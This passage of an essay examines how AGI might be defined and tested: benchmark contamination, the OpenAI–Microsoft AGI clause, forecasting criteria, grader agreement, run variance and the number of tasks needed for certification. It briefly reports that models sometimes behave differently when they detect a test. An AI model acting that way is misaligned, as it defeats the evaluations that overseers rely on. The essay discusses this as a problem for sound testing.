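Developers can get a similar effect without copying the questions. Branford and Kraft describe a suspicion that some have fitted their training examples closely to SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model repairs faults in real software projects. They also quote Yann LeCun's admission that the results for Meta's Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit", with different versions of the model taking different tests. In another case they recount, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and kept this private until it announced o3's results on it. OpenAI had promised,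 but only verbally, not to train on the problems. Everyone else therefore had to take the score on trust, although none of this shows that OpenAI broke its promise.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had reviewed for quality. The auditors examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The rate among the remaining tasks may well be lower, since the auditors chose tasks that models often failed. They also found that some of the tasks were in leading models' training data. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

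The two faults make each other worse. Suppose a check requires a function name that the task never mentions. A good programmer who hasn't seen the official solution will probably choose another name and fail, while a model that remembers the solution will pass. On such tasks, a higher score is evidence of a better memory, and models that solve the problem themselves are at a disadvantage.

Models also sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so even a sound task may not show how they behave in ordinary use.

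Sceptics and enthusiasts can both misuse these findings. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the view that AGI is impossible, and argues that recent audits seriously undermine the benchmark evidence against that view. The audits do weaken that evidence, but flaws in benchmarks don't show that AGI is impossible, so the case for impossibility needs other support. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, with 20 language models. It warns against denying too early that models can reason, and against overrating them because of contaminated tests.

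### Which problems go away?

Capability definitions remove the problem of deciding which inner process counts as real intelligence. Under them, Block's table, if it could exist, would simply be a very capable machine. They also make vagueness easier to deal with, because people can settle what "most cognitive tasks" means by listing the tasks. Listing the right inner processes would require a theory that nobody has.

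Definitions that are not form-centric still have the other problems. A tester must choose and weight the tasks, keep them out of the training data, grade the answers correctly, and infer from a sample how the system would do on everything else. That inference is harder for these definitions than for form-centric ones because the whole verdict depends on it. Economic definitions have all these problems and the added difficulty that the value of work changes, though a new job from a real client is a test that no model can have seen before.

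In the table, "worse" means that a problem is more serious for that kind of definition than for at least one of the others. The ratings for form-centric definitions apply to tests that rely partly on behaviour, as tests must until testers can read a model's organization directly.

| Problem | Form-centric | Capability | Economic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring the inner process from behaviour | Present: the verdict is about the process | Absent: any process will do | Absent: clients pay for results |
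| Extending a result to untried cases | Present: a process found on some inputs may not operate on others | Worse: the verdict is a claim about untried tasks | Worse: jobs also differ between clients and change over time |
| Vague terms | Worse: no accepted theory identifies the right processes | Present: "most cognitive tasks" needs a list | Present: "most" can mean jobs, hours or wages |
| Choosing and weighting tasks | Absent: the verdict doesn't depend on a total score | Present: somebody has to set the weights | Worse: automation changes the prices behind the weights |
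| Contamination | Worse: a remembered answer is no evidence of the required process | Present: the pass is real for that task but misleading about others | Present: old projects can leak, though new jobs can't |
| Faulty tasks and grading | Present: a bad task can hide the right process | Present: a bad task can reject a right answer | Worse: much real work has no answer key |
| Models that recognize a test | Present: they may use a different process under test | Present: the score may not hold in ordinary use | Present: a sample project can look like a test |

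A definition that mixes kinds has the problems of more than one kind. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), for instance, sets out structural requirements for general intelligence and argues that gains on existing benchmarks don't show that language models meet them, because the benchmarks don't cover the full set. If a definition combined those requirements with the ability to do most paid work, showing that a system met it would take separate evidence for each part.

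## Is a yes-or-no verdict worth seeking?

A tester with good evidence about every part of a definition would still have to decide whether to reduce that evidence to a yes or a no. A yes-or-no verdict leaves out most of the detail, so it makes sense only if somebody needs one. OpenAI and Microsoft once needed one for a contract, and forecasters need one to find out whose predictions were right.

### The AGI clause

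Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and gained the right to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, but only technology that came before AGI. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this limit, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, notes that a contract like OpenAI's with Microsoft needs a more concrete definition of AGI than the one in OpenAI's charter. He quotes a December 2024 report that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work, so the profit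 threshold was only part of the definition.

The reported wording concerns the *ability* to generate profits, which is harder to check than profits already earned. Suppose OpenAI had built a system that earned $5 billion in its first year. It might go on to earn $100 billion over twenty years, or a competitor might copy it within two years. OpenAI could have claimed on the first day that the system had the ability, and Microsoft could have replied that nobody would know until the money came in. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early.

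In October 2025 the two companies changed this. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Six months later the two companies changed the terms again.

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
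| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface | Until AGI | Ended |

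The October announcement, which Microsoft (2025) also published, doesn't give criteria for the panel, name its members or state who would choose them. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged, but they didn't reveal the definition. The panel may therefore have had a standard to apply, but outsiders couldn't know what it was.

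An independent panel would have removed the worry about a self-interested judge. But independent experts, such as Agüera y Arcas and Marcus, also disagree about AGI. Unless the secret definition was very precise, the verdict might have depended mainly on who sat on the panel.

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison took this to mean that the clause no longer applied, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), a Brazilian report, adds that the panel no longer exists and OpenAI no longer has to announce AGI.

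OpenAI and Microsoft had replaced AGI, a disputed concept, with a date and a sum of money in their contract. This is some evidence that AGI made a poor contract term, but the companies also had other reasons to renegotiate. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared could violate the existing contract. Still, they could have kept the AGI clause and changed the rest of the contract. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months later, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether AGI had been reached.

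### What forecasters count as AGI

The forecasting site Metaculus can't drop the concept of AGI so easily, because its users want to predict when AGI will arrive. In two of its best-known questions, users forecast the date of the first "weakly general" AI system and of the first "general" one. Each question lists four tasks that a single system must complete.

| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
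| Pass a text-only imitation game of the kind used for the Loebner Prize's silver award | Pass a two-hour imitation game with text, images and audio, against judges trying to catch it out |
| Score 90% on hard puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
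| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a suitable robot body |

The system must also be unified enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question, so a developer can't simply combine four specialized programs. A question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that an existing system could meet the criteria. For the harder question, a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can also decide by majority vote. The date that counts is the date the developers first described the system publicly, which may be long before anyone agrees that it passed.

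The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention another Metaculus question, about "human-machine intelligence parity", in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). The machine has to outscore at least two of three graduate students on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. A system could do that and fail at everything else.

The four easier tasks also fall far short of what most people mean by AGI. A system could pass them all without being able to remember yesterday's conversation or do a day's paid work. A much better system could fail because of the limit on SAT papers in its training data. A model trained on a large part of the web has probably seen more than ten, and outsiders can't count them. The Loebner Prize contest has stopped running, so somebody would have to judge whether a system would have won it.

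The harder list has the opposite fault, because an AI that could do every desk job in the world but couldn't control a robot would satisfy Mollick's definition and fail this one. A system also needs all four tasks, so AGI arrives only when AI can do the last of them. If AI managed the conversation, the exam and the programming by 2027 but the model car only in 2033, the answer would be 2033, and anyone who used the forecast as a guide to the future of office work would be six years off. The programming task could also be impossible to pass without cheating, because faulty checks on 16% of the problems, as in SWE-bench Verified, would limit a system to a score of 84%.

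Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Metaculus uses something close to a rule. Forecasters can see what it covers and estimate the odds of its being met, even if they think that building a model car has little to do with intelligence. OpenAI's panel, as far as outsiders could tell, would have applied a standard. It could have ignored a silly technicality, but no outsider could have predicted its verdict with much confidence.

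### Objections to a single threshold

Narayanan and Kapoor think that nothing special happens when AI crosses the threshold for AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists could see at once that their bomb worked, and it soon changed world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to be harder to recognize and slower to have an effect. Firms have to build products around a new technology, train people to use it and reorganize their work, which took decades with electricity and computers. Narayanan and Kapoor also separate an AI's capability, the tasks it can do, from its power, which depends on what people let it control. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to change what they do.

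They allow an exception for AI that improves AI, which might cause sudden changes, and they want early warning systems for it. They add that a system could be AGI without being close to this, or close to it without being AGI. This is an argument for keeping a threshold, but a narrower one than AGI.

Their claim that a declaration of AGI "is not an actionable event" was also too strong in 2025, when a declaration could have ended some of Microsoft's rights. They could fairly reply that the contract created that consequence, and that the technology would have been much the same the day before the declaration.

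Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can tell whether a system is AGI when it is released. For example, whether an AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether we let it run experiments on people, which we shouldn't. This is a good objection to definitions based on actual effects. Morris and colleagues avoid it by counting what a system *could* do if people deployed it, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any simulation of a workplace is realistic enough to show this.

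Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, raise objections that would apply even if AGI's arrival were obvious. They argue that the concept contains value judgements that people often present as technical. Anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities matter, and OpenAI's charter, for instance, gives priority to economic value. They make the same objection to attempts at a universal measure, such as Legg and Hutter's. They compare the dispute over AGI to those over privacy and fairness, where people disagree partly because they want different things.

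More testing can't settle that kind of disagreement. In the earlier example of an economy with 100 workers, the verdict depended on whether we counted jobs, wages or hours, even though nobody disputed what the AI could do. Someone who cares most about how people spend their lives might count hours, while an investor might count wages.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also think that AGI is a harmful goal for research. They say this goal encourages scientists to make vague claims that no experiment could refute, and to pursue high benchmark scores instead of useful results. It also lets scientists put off deciding what a system is for, since a general system is supposedly for everything. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this "generality debt", because somebody will have to do that work later. They doubt that even ARC, a benchmark meant to broaden research, does more good than harm, because media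 attention turns it into one more score to chase. They would prefer many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

Much of this harm is real, but it is less clear that the goal of AGI causes it. In one of their own examples, the field neglected deep learning, the approach behind today's language models, for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which applied hand-written rules within a single speciality. Expert systems had specific goals, and the investment still turned out badly. The example supports pursuing several approaches at once more than it supports giving up AGI as a goal.

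A concept can also be a bad goal for research and still be useful elsewhere. Few teachers think passing an exam should be the purpose of education, but universities still need a way to decide whom to admit.

### Lines through vague concepts

Laws and contracts often need a line where no natural one exists. People don't change much overnight when they turn 18, but election officials have to know who can vote, so most countries let people vote from that age. This excludes some sensible seventeen-year-olds, but interviewing every voter about their maturity would be slower and much easier to abuse.

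Age works well as a cut-off because officials can check it easily, hardly anyone can fake it for long, and most people mature at a broadly similar pace. The closest equivalent for AI may be the amount of computing used to train a model. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's models would be subject to computing thresholds if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it. A company can measure its computing fairly precisely, but as methods improve, the same amount produces a more capable model, so a fixed cut-off would mark a higher level of ability over time.

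Legal blindness is a closer comparison, because it depends on a test score. In the United States, a person qualifies if her better eye, even with glasses, can only read from 20 feet what a normal eye reads from 200. Many people who qualify can still see a fair amount. This causes little confusion, since the rule is for deciding who gets certain benefits, not for defining blindness. Two companies could similarly agree on what counts as AGI for one contract. But doctors already had a reliable eye chart when lawmakers chose the cut-off, and there is no accepted measure for AGI.

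Where to draw the line for AGI also depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a safety rule requires extra precautions for AGI. Taking them unnecessarily would cost $1 billion, and failing to take them for a system that is AGI would cost $9 billion. The precautions are then worthwhile if the chance that the system is AGI is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Now suppose a contract ends when AGI arrives, and ending it wrongly or continuing it wrongly would each cost $5 billion. The cut-off is then 5 / (5 + 5), or 50%. A system with a 30% chance of being AGI should count as AGI under the safety rule but not under the contract, so a single official verdict would be wrong for one of them.

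Some disputes involving AGI can be settled without deciding whether a system is AGI. Elon Musk sued OpenAI, alleging in part that it had violated its charitable mission to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. The Information reports that the judge told jurors "this isn't a technical case" and directed them to consider whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. They could do that without first agreeing on what AGI is.

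### What a profile or a narrower threshold leaves out

A profile of abilities, like those that Hendrycks and colleagues or Burnell and colleagues propose, contains more information than a verdict, because readers can reach a verdict by applying their own cut-off to the profile but can't work out the profile from a "yes". But a contract can't pay out on ten separate numbers without a rule for combining them, and whoever writes that rule has to choose the weights again.

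A narrower threshold is easier to act on. Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*, observes that people mostly use the term either to predict a great change or to say that AI still has a long way to go. She suggests that people who expect a great change should name the milestone that would trigger it and explain why. One candidate is fully automated AI research, which could make AI improve extremely fast. Another is AI that is as adaptable as people. The two milestones would call for different evidence, but this isn't apparent when two people both say they expect "AGI".

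If there were a series of thresholds, less would depend on any one of them. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman also want what Pachocki wants: agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up. The companies would still have to agree on a scale that showed when a system had reached the next step.

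Narrow thresholds cover only the abilities that somebody thought to list. Suppose a safety policy has separate limits for hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and a system falls just short of all three. It might do more damage by combining these abilities than a system that exceeds only one limit, but it wouldn't trigger any precautions. Similarly, an employer may know that a system can prepare accounts and write code, but not whether it could learn a job that doesn't exist yet. Calling a system "general" means predicting that it can handle such unlisted cases, and a verdict based on a good test would give the employer some reason to rely on that prediction.

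Giving up the verdict can also make it harder to hold people to their predictions. In August 2025, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* reports that he and Pachocki later set a target of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" when the time came. That target is narrower than AGI but no easier to check, because a company that chooses the definition at the deadline is very unlikely to miss it. Metaculus's model-car test is a poor measure of intelligence, but anyone will be able to see whether a robot has built the car.

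## What would a trustworthy test have to satisfy?

A trustworthy test needs a result that outsiders can check, like Metaculus's model car, and evidence that the result is relevant to AGI. Researchers have published several lists of requirements for such a test. The lists overlap less than one might expect because each addresses a different worry.

### What the published lists ask for

*The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (McPherson, 2021) applies twelve factors from Legg and Hutter to two groups of proposed tests. The factors include validity, informativeness (whether the result separates systems of similar ability), objectivity, a complete statement of the rules, and practicality. The first group consists of pass-or-fail tests, such as making coffee in an ordinary kitchen, and the second consists of ARC and a set of olympiad problems for primary-school children, which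 both give a score.

McPherson concludes that benchmarks beat single-task tests on every factor. He has a point about informativeness, since a developer learns little from being told only that a system failed. His case on validity is weaker. He considers benchmarks valid because testers can show statistically that scores correlate with later performance, but someone still has to show this for each benchmark. He also wanted a tool for driving progress, so his list of factors omits who runs the test, what software surrounds the model, and who may change the rules.

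In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) examines tests of AI agents, systems that use tools to work through a task in many steps. He divides testing into three stages: someone produces the tasks, often simulates the user or customer, and grades the result. Each stage can go wrong. In one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. In another study, swapping one simulated customer for another changed success rates by up to nine percentage points.

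Caban sets an upper limit on the valid signal left after all the stages by multiplying the shares that each stage keeps. If the stages keep 70%, 80% and 75%, the limit is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42%. He calls this a heuristic, and more than 42% could survive, because the three faults might all spoil the same tasks, which would leave 70%. His advice to check each stage separately doesn't depend on the formula.

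Much of that advice is about graders. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of answers and agree on 90% of them. If each had passed 90% of answers at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Their agreement is therefore only 8 percentage points better than chance, out of a possible 18, or 44%. Statistics that make this correction have been standard in psychology for decades, but Caban found none in 26 of the 55 papers on agent evaluation he surveyed.

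One such statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Caban would accept 0.67 for exploratory work and require 0.80 when a score decides whether a company may release a system. Three psychiatrists who rated language models' answers about mental health had an alpha of −0.2, which means they agreed less than chance would predict. Caban says that people who get such a figure should admit that nobody has specified the construct well enough, not lower the threshold. The judges of Marcus and Brundage's bet could check their own agreement in the same way before they rule on whether a novel is of Pulitzer calibre.

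Agreement alone is not enough, however, because a scoring method can be perfectly reliable and still be wrong. For example, a program that marks an answer correct if it contains "Paris" will accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

### Grading the definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the definition that a test starts from. It borrows a method from design science, the study of how to build and evaluate useful artefacts, and asks how well each definition could settle a public dispute. It uses six criteria:

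1. Operationalizability: could competent people turn the definition into a test and agree on the outcome? A definition that no system could ever fail gets a low grade.
2. Generality: does the definition require breadth, either across domains fixed in advance or on tasks the system wasn't prepared for? The grade is low if the person making the claim can choose the tasks.
3. Explicitness about autonomy: does it say whether the system must set its own goals? A definition can require autonomy or exclude it and still get a high grade, but silence gets a low one.
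4. Reference standard: if the system must be "better than humans", which humans, and at what?
5. Procedural stability: will the rule mean the same thing next year? Changes should leave a record and apply only to later results.
6. Governance: who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal, and who may revise the rule?

The first five receive a grade of low, partial or high. The sixth is a written audit with no grade, because a company's interest in a verdict doesn't make its definition false.

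| Definition | Operational | General | Autonomy | Standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Beats people at most cognitive tasks" | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human ability battery (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
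| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The first row combines popular claims and is not any one person's definition. The framework also includes the position that nobody should seek a single definition, which gets a low grade for operationalizability and no others.

OpenAI's charter gets "partial" for generality because "most economically valuable work" suggests breadth but lets someone choose the occupations later. No definition gets a high grade for stability. For example, ARC's designers published their reasons for each new version, but scores aren't comparable from one version to the next.

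Some of the grades are debatable. The human ability battery gets "high" for operationalizability because it draws on a century of standardized testing. But Hendrycks and colleagues let testers choose their own questions and expect them to reach different estimates, which seems closer to the framework's description of "partial". One person selected and graded all the definitions, and no independent graders have tried the framework yet, a limitation disclosed in the framework itself.

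Caban's survey gives some idea of what might happen if they did. He and three language models coded the same 55 papers. They agreed well on which statistic a paper had reported (an alpha of 0.83) but much less on whether that statistic was suitable (0.54). Giving a grade like "partial" for generality requires a judgement more like the one about suitability.

Applying the framework to the charter shows that a company with a stake in the verdict wrote the definition, nobody is responsible for certifying that it has been met, and outsiders cannot appeal. The company could also gain from either verdict, since announcing AGI helps it raise money and denying that it has AGI may reduce regulation. The expert panel of 2025 would have provided outside verification but left the criteria secret.

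A definition could do well on all of this and still make a poor test. Metaculus's harder question lists four varied tasks in advance, with pass marks, so it would probably score well, but it leaves out nearly everything a mind can do. The framework is for judging whether people could use a definition to settle a dispute. It doesn't cover whether they would be measuring general intelligence, which is the question of validity that McPherson and Caban put first.

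### A combined list

The following list combines the main requirements with lessons from the tests that companies and researchers have already run.

| Requirement | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| A stated construct and population of tasks | Two testers measure different things under one name, or a company picks tasks that suit its system |
| Unseen tasks | A system passes from memory or narrow practice |
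| A specified human baseline | "Human level" slides between a typical adult, a graduate and an expert |
| Fixed rules for harness, tools and cost | Nobody can tell what earned the score, or a system wins by spending without limit |
| A threshold set in advance | Someone moves the pass mark after seeing the result |
| Repeated runs | A lucky run looks like an ability |
| Independent administration | A developer reports its best attempt and keeps quiet about the others |
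| A public rule for revision | A critic or a company changes the test to reverse a verdict |

The harness rule would have prevented much of the confusion over whether Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

Someone has to choose the acceptable failure rate, because statistics can't supply it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) compares this choice to setting a speed limit. Some people will die in accidents even if everyone obeys the limit, and society accepts this in return for faster travel. Once someone has chosen the rate, a tester can calculate and publish the number of tasks before the test begins.

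Repeated attempts can also undermine the threshold. Suppose a system that should fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If its developer can run it on ten fresh versions of the test and report only the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 40%. An independent administrator therefore has to record every attempt, including any the developer abandons.

### Would it pass again tomorrow?

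Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three language models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs. They repeated each set-up ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, although it should make a model always choose its most likely next token. Small differences in how computers round numbers and group requests can still change a token. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their text, and a small early difference could lead an agent towards a different solution.

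The standard deviation between runs was typically around 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so if a company announces a two-point improvement from one run of each model, the new model may be no better. Averaging ten runs of each model would cut the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.7 points.

An agent's average score can stay steady across runs while its results on individual checks change. *AgentLens* (2026) tested a mid-range coding agent five times and found that its overall score hardly moved, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100. But of the 32 individual checks, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and gave mixed results on the other 16. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports similar inconsistency in a Claude Sonnet model, which passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once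 in five runs but only 12 of them every time.

A test for AGI needs a definition of what counts as being able to do a task. Bjarnason and colleagues report that one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% is the relevant figure for judging what a system might do in the hands of an attacker, who can keep trying, while the 15.5% is relevant to an employer who wants to leave the system unsupervised. The people who take the test to set the human baseline need the same number of attempts, because their performance varies too.

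Success on identical attempts is only part of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four dimensions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency, or behaving the same way each time;
- robustness, such as responding equally well to "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan";
- predictability, or knowing when one is likely to fail;
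- safety, which here means limited damage when something goes wrong.

A study of 15 models on two benchmarks found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of releases, while accuracy had risen much more. The study came out before Astra, so it doesn't show how reliable the newest models are.

The paper's consistency score for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1, the maximum, so the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy. The paper rightly keeps safety out of the overall average, because an agent that behaves well 99 times and deletes a company's database the hundredth time would have an excellent average.

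### Requirements that pull against each other

Secrecy keeps tasks out of training data, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. OpenAI's auditors found the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the tasks. If the tasks had been secret, a system might have kept losing marks for correct answers, and only the test's owners could have discovered why.

In *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, Šprogar (2025) proposes twelve properties that he thinks any AGI must have, and publishes a test for each. In one test, a system is shown ten-bit patterns that shift one place to the right at each step, then has to predict how an unfamiliar pattern will change. Most of the tests use random variation, which makes the sequences hard to memorize, but this one uses a fixed example, and an engineer could build in a rule that shifts patterns to the right.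 Šprogar accepts that a pass means something only if the developers didn't know the tests, but outsiders would have trouble confirming this because the tests are public.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the specification, the grading rules and some sample tasks, and let independent auditors see the rest. The administrator could use each secret task for one round of testing and then release it. This is expensive because someone has to keep writing new tasks, and the secret tasks can still leak. Unless a company hands over its model, the administrator has to send the tasks to the company's computers every time it runs the test.

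New tasks also make results harder to compare over time. Exam boards deal with this by reusing some questions in successive exams, which shows whether a rise in marks came from better students or an easier exam. In an AI test, those reused questions would be the most likely to leak.

Fixed harness rules can also be unfair, because one company's model may work badly with software that suits another's. OpenAI made this complaint about ARC-AGI-3. A tester could publish two results for each system, one with the common harness and one with the developer's own, under the same spending limit. But the tester would have to say in advance which result counts towards the verdict.

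### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose the threshold is a failure rate below 1%. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 99% chance of passing any one task, so its chance of passing n independent tasks in a row is 0.99ⁿ. The tester wants this to be at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, a system needs to pass 299 tasks without a failure. The rule of three approximates the highest failure rate consistent with a perfect record, at the same confidence level, by dividing 3 by the number of tasks passed. For 299 tasks this is 3/299, or about 1%.

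General intelligence covers many domains, and 299 tasks spread over all of them could miss a weakness in one. If the tester judges 100 domains separately, with 299 tasks each, the test needs 29,900 tasks.

With that many domains, a system is likely to pass in some by luck. If it fails 1% of the time in every domain, it will still pass in about five of the hundred. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% risk equally among the domains, allowing each a risk of 0.05%. Each domain then needs 757 trials without a failure, or 75,700 in total, for the tester to be 95% confident in all 100 results together.

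The correction matters if the tester publishes a list of the domains that a system has passed. It isn't needed for a single verdict that requires a clean result in every domain, because a system with even one bad domain would have at most a 5% chance of passing that domain. For that verdict, 29,900 tasks would be enough.

But a test that allows no failures would reject excellent systems. A system that fails once in a thousand tasks has a 74% chance of passing 299 in a row, but over 29,900 tasks it would fail about 30 times and would almost certainly not earn the certificate. The tester can allow some failures by using more tasks. For the same confidence in one domain, allowing one failure takes 473 tasks, and two takes 628.

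*CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying trained agents, points out that the number of tasks needed rises steeply for systems whose failure rate is close to the limit. A system with a true failure rate of 0.9% would need roughly 25,000 tasks in a single domain to have an even chance of showing that its rate is below 1%.

Stricter limits on failure rates are even harder to verify. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand requests has a 73% chance of giving none on a well-known set of 313 harmful requests. Verifying the one-in-a-billion limit that aviation uses for catastrophic failures would take about three billion runs without a failure by sampling alone, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026).

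A 1% limit may also be too strict for AGI, because skilled people fail more often than that at many tasks. If people fail 10% of the time, 29 tasks without a failure are enough to show that a system does better. But the human rate is also estimated from a sample, so a careful comparison needs more tasks and a large group of people.

### Random tasks from what?

A company with enough money could write 75,700 tasks. It would be harder to draw them at random from everything AGI should be able to do, as the calculation requires, because the tester would have to know what that includes and how much each part counts.

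Testers have no list of all cognitive tasks to draw from, so they mostly use tasks that somebody has already written or that a program can grade. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that even for more limited AI systems, existing test cases often don't follow the pattern of real use. Caban cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the abilities that matter for European AI law. Most of the relevant questions tested whether models make things up, and none tested whether a model could evade human oversight.

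Drawing more tasks from a bank can't make up for the tasks the bank leaves out. To certify a failure rate below 1% without assuming anything about the missing tasks, a tester would need a bank that covered more than 99% of what AGI should be able to do. Nobody can show that a bank covers that much without a complete list of what AGI should be able to do.

The tasks also have to be independent. If someone writes 30 puzzles and makes ten versions of each by changing the names and numbers, a system that can do one version can probably do the other nine. The 300 results may then provide little more evidence than 30, and 30 results with no failures show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Running the same 30 puzzles ten times has the same problem.

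*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a procedure for limiting the chance that a system will fail after release in a way nobody saw during testing. This would help a tester who can't list every weakness in advance, but the procedure also needs independent inputs, and it doesn't cover failures on inputs the tester would never draw.

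Sampling the requests people send to AI systems would avoid some of the test-writer's bias. But people soon stop asking for things a system does badly, so those tasks would gradually drop out of the sample.

A tester could instead draw tasks at random from an existing list, such as the work tasks in a government database of occupations. The calculation would then be sound, apart from the difficulty of turning each entry into a gradable task. The certificate would cover only the listed tasks, and calling the system AGI would require a further argument that a system that can do those tasks can also do the rest.

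## What scientific progress would such a test need?

Before calling a system AGI because it passed a list of tasks, a tester needs a reason to expect it to succeed at tasks that aren't on the list. Nobody yet understands machines as well as driving examiners understand human drivers, though researchers have started to look for that kind of understanding.

### Predicting success on a new task

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks and AI systems on the same scales. Each of its 18 rubrics rates one demand that a question makes, from 0 for none to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover knowledge of different fields. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

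In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. The puzzle might rate 4 on the scale for understanding other minds and 0 on the scale for reasoning about quantities. Zhou and colleagues have no scales for working memory or processing speed because they don't think these reveal much about AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues include both in their battery.

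The method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o applies the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.
2. The researchers give the questions to 15 language models.
3. For each scale, they plot a model's success rate against the level of demand, leaving out questions that demand more on some other scale.
4. They take the level at which the model succeeds half the time as its ability on that scale.
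5. For each model, they train a simple statistical program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model will get it right.

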